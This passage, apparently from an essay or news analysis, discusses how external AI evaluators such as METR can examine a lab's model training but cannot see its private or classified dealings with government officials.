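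The evaluators' work, as announced, also doesn't cover a lab's dealings with officials. METR can study how Anthropic trains a model, but that won't reveal whether a general has privately asked for a favor. Someone would have to examine the company's correspondence with the government to find out. If the request was classified, that person would need a clearance, which the government could refuse or withdraw.
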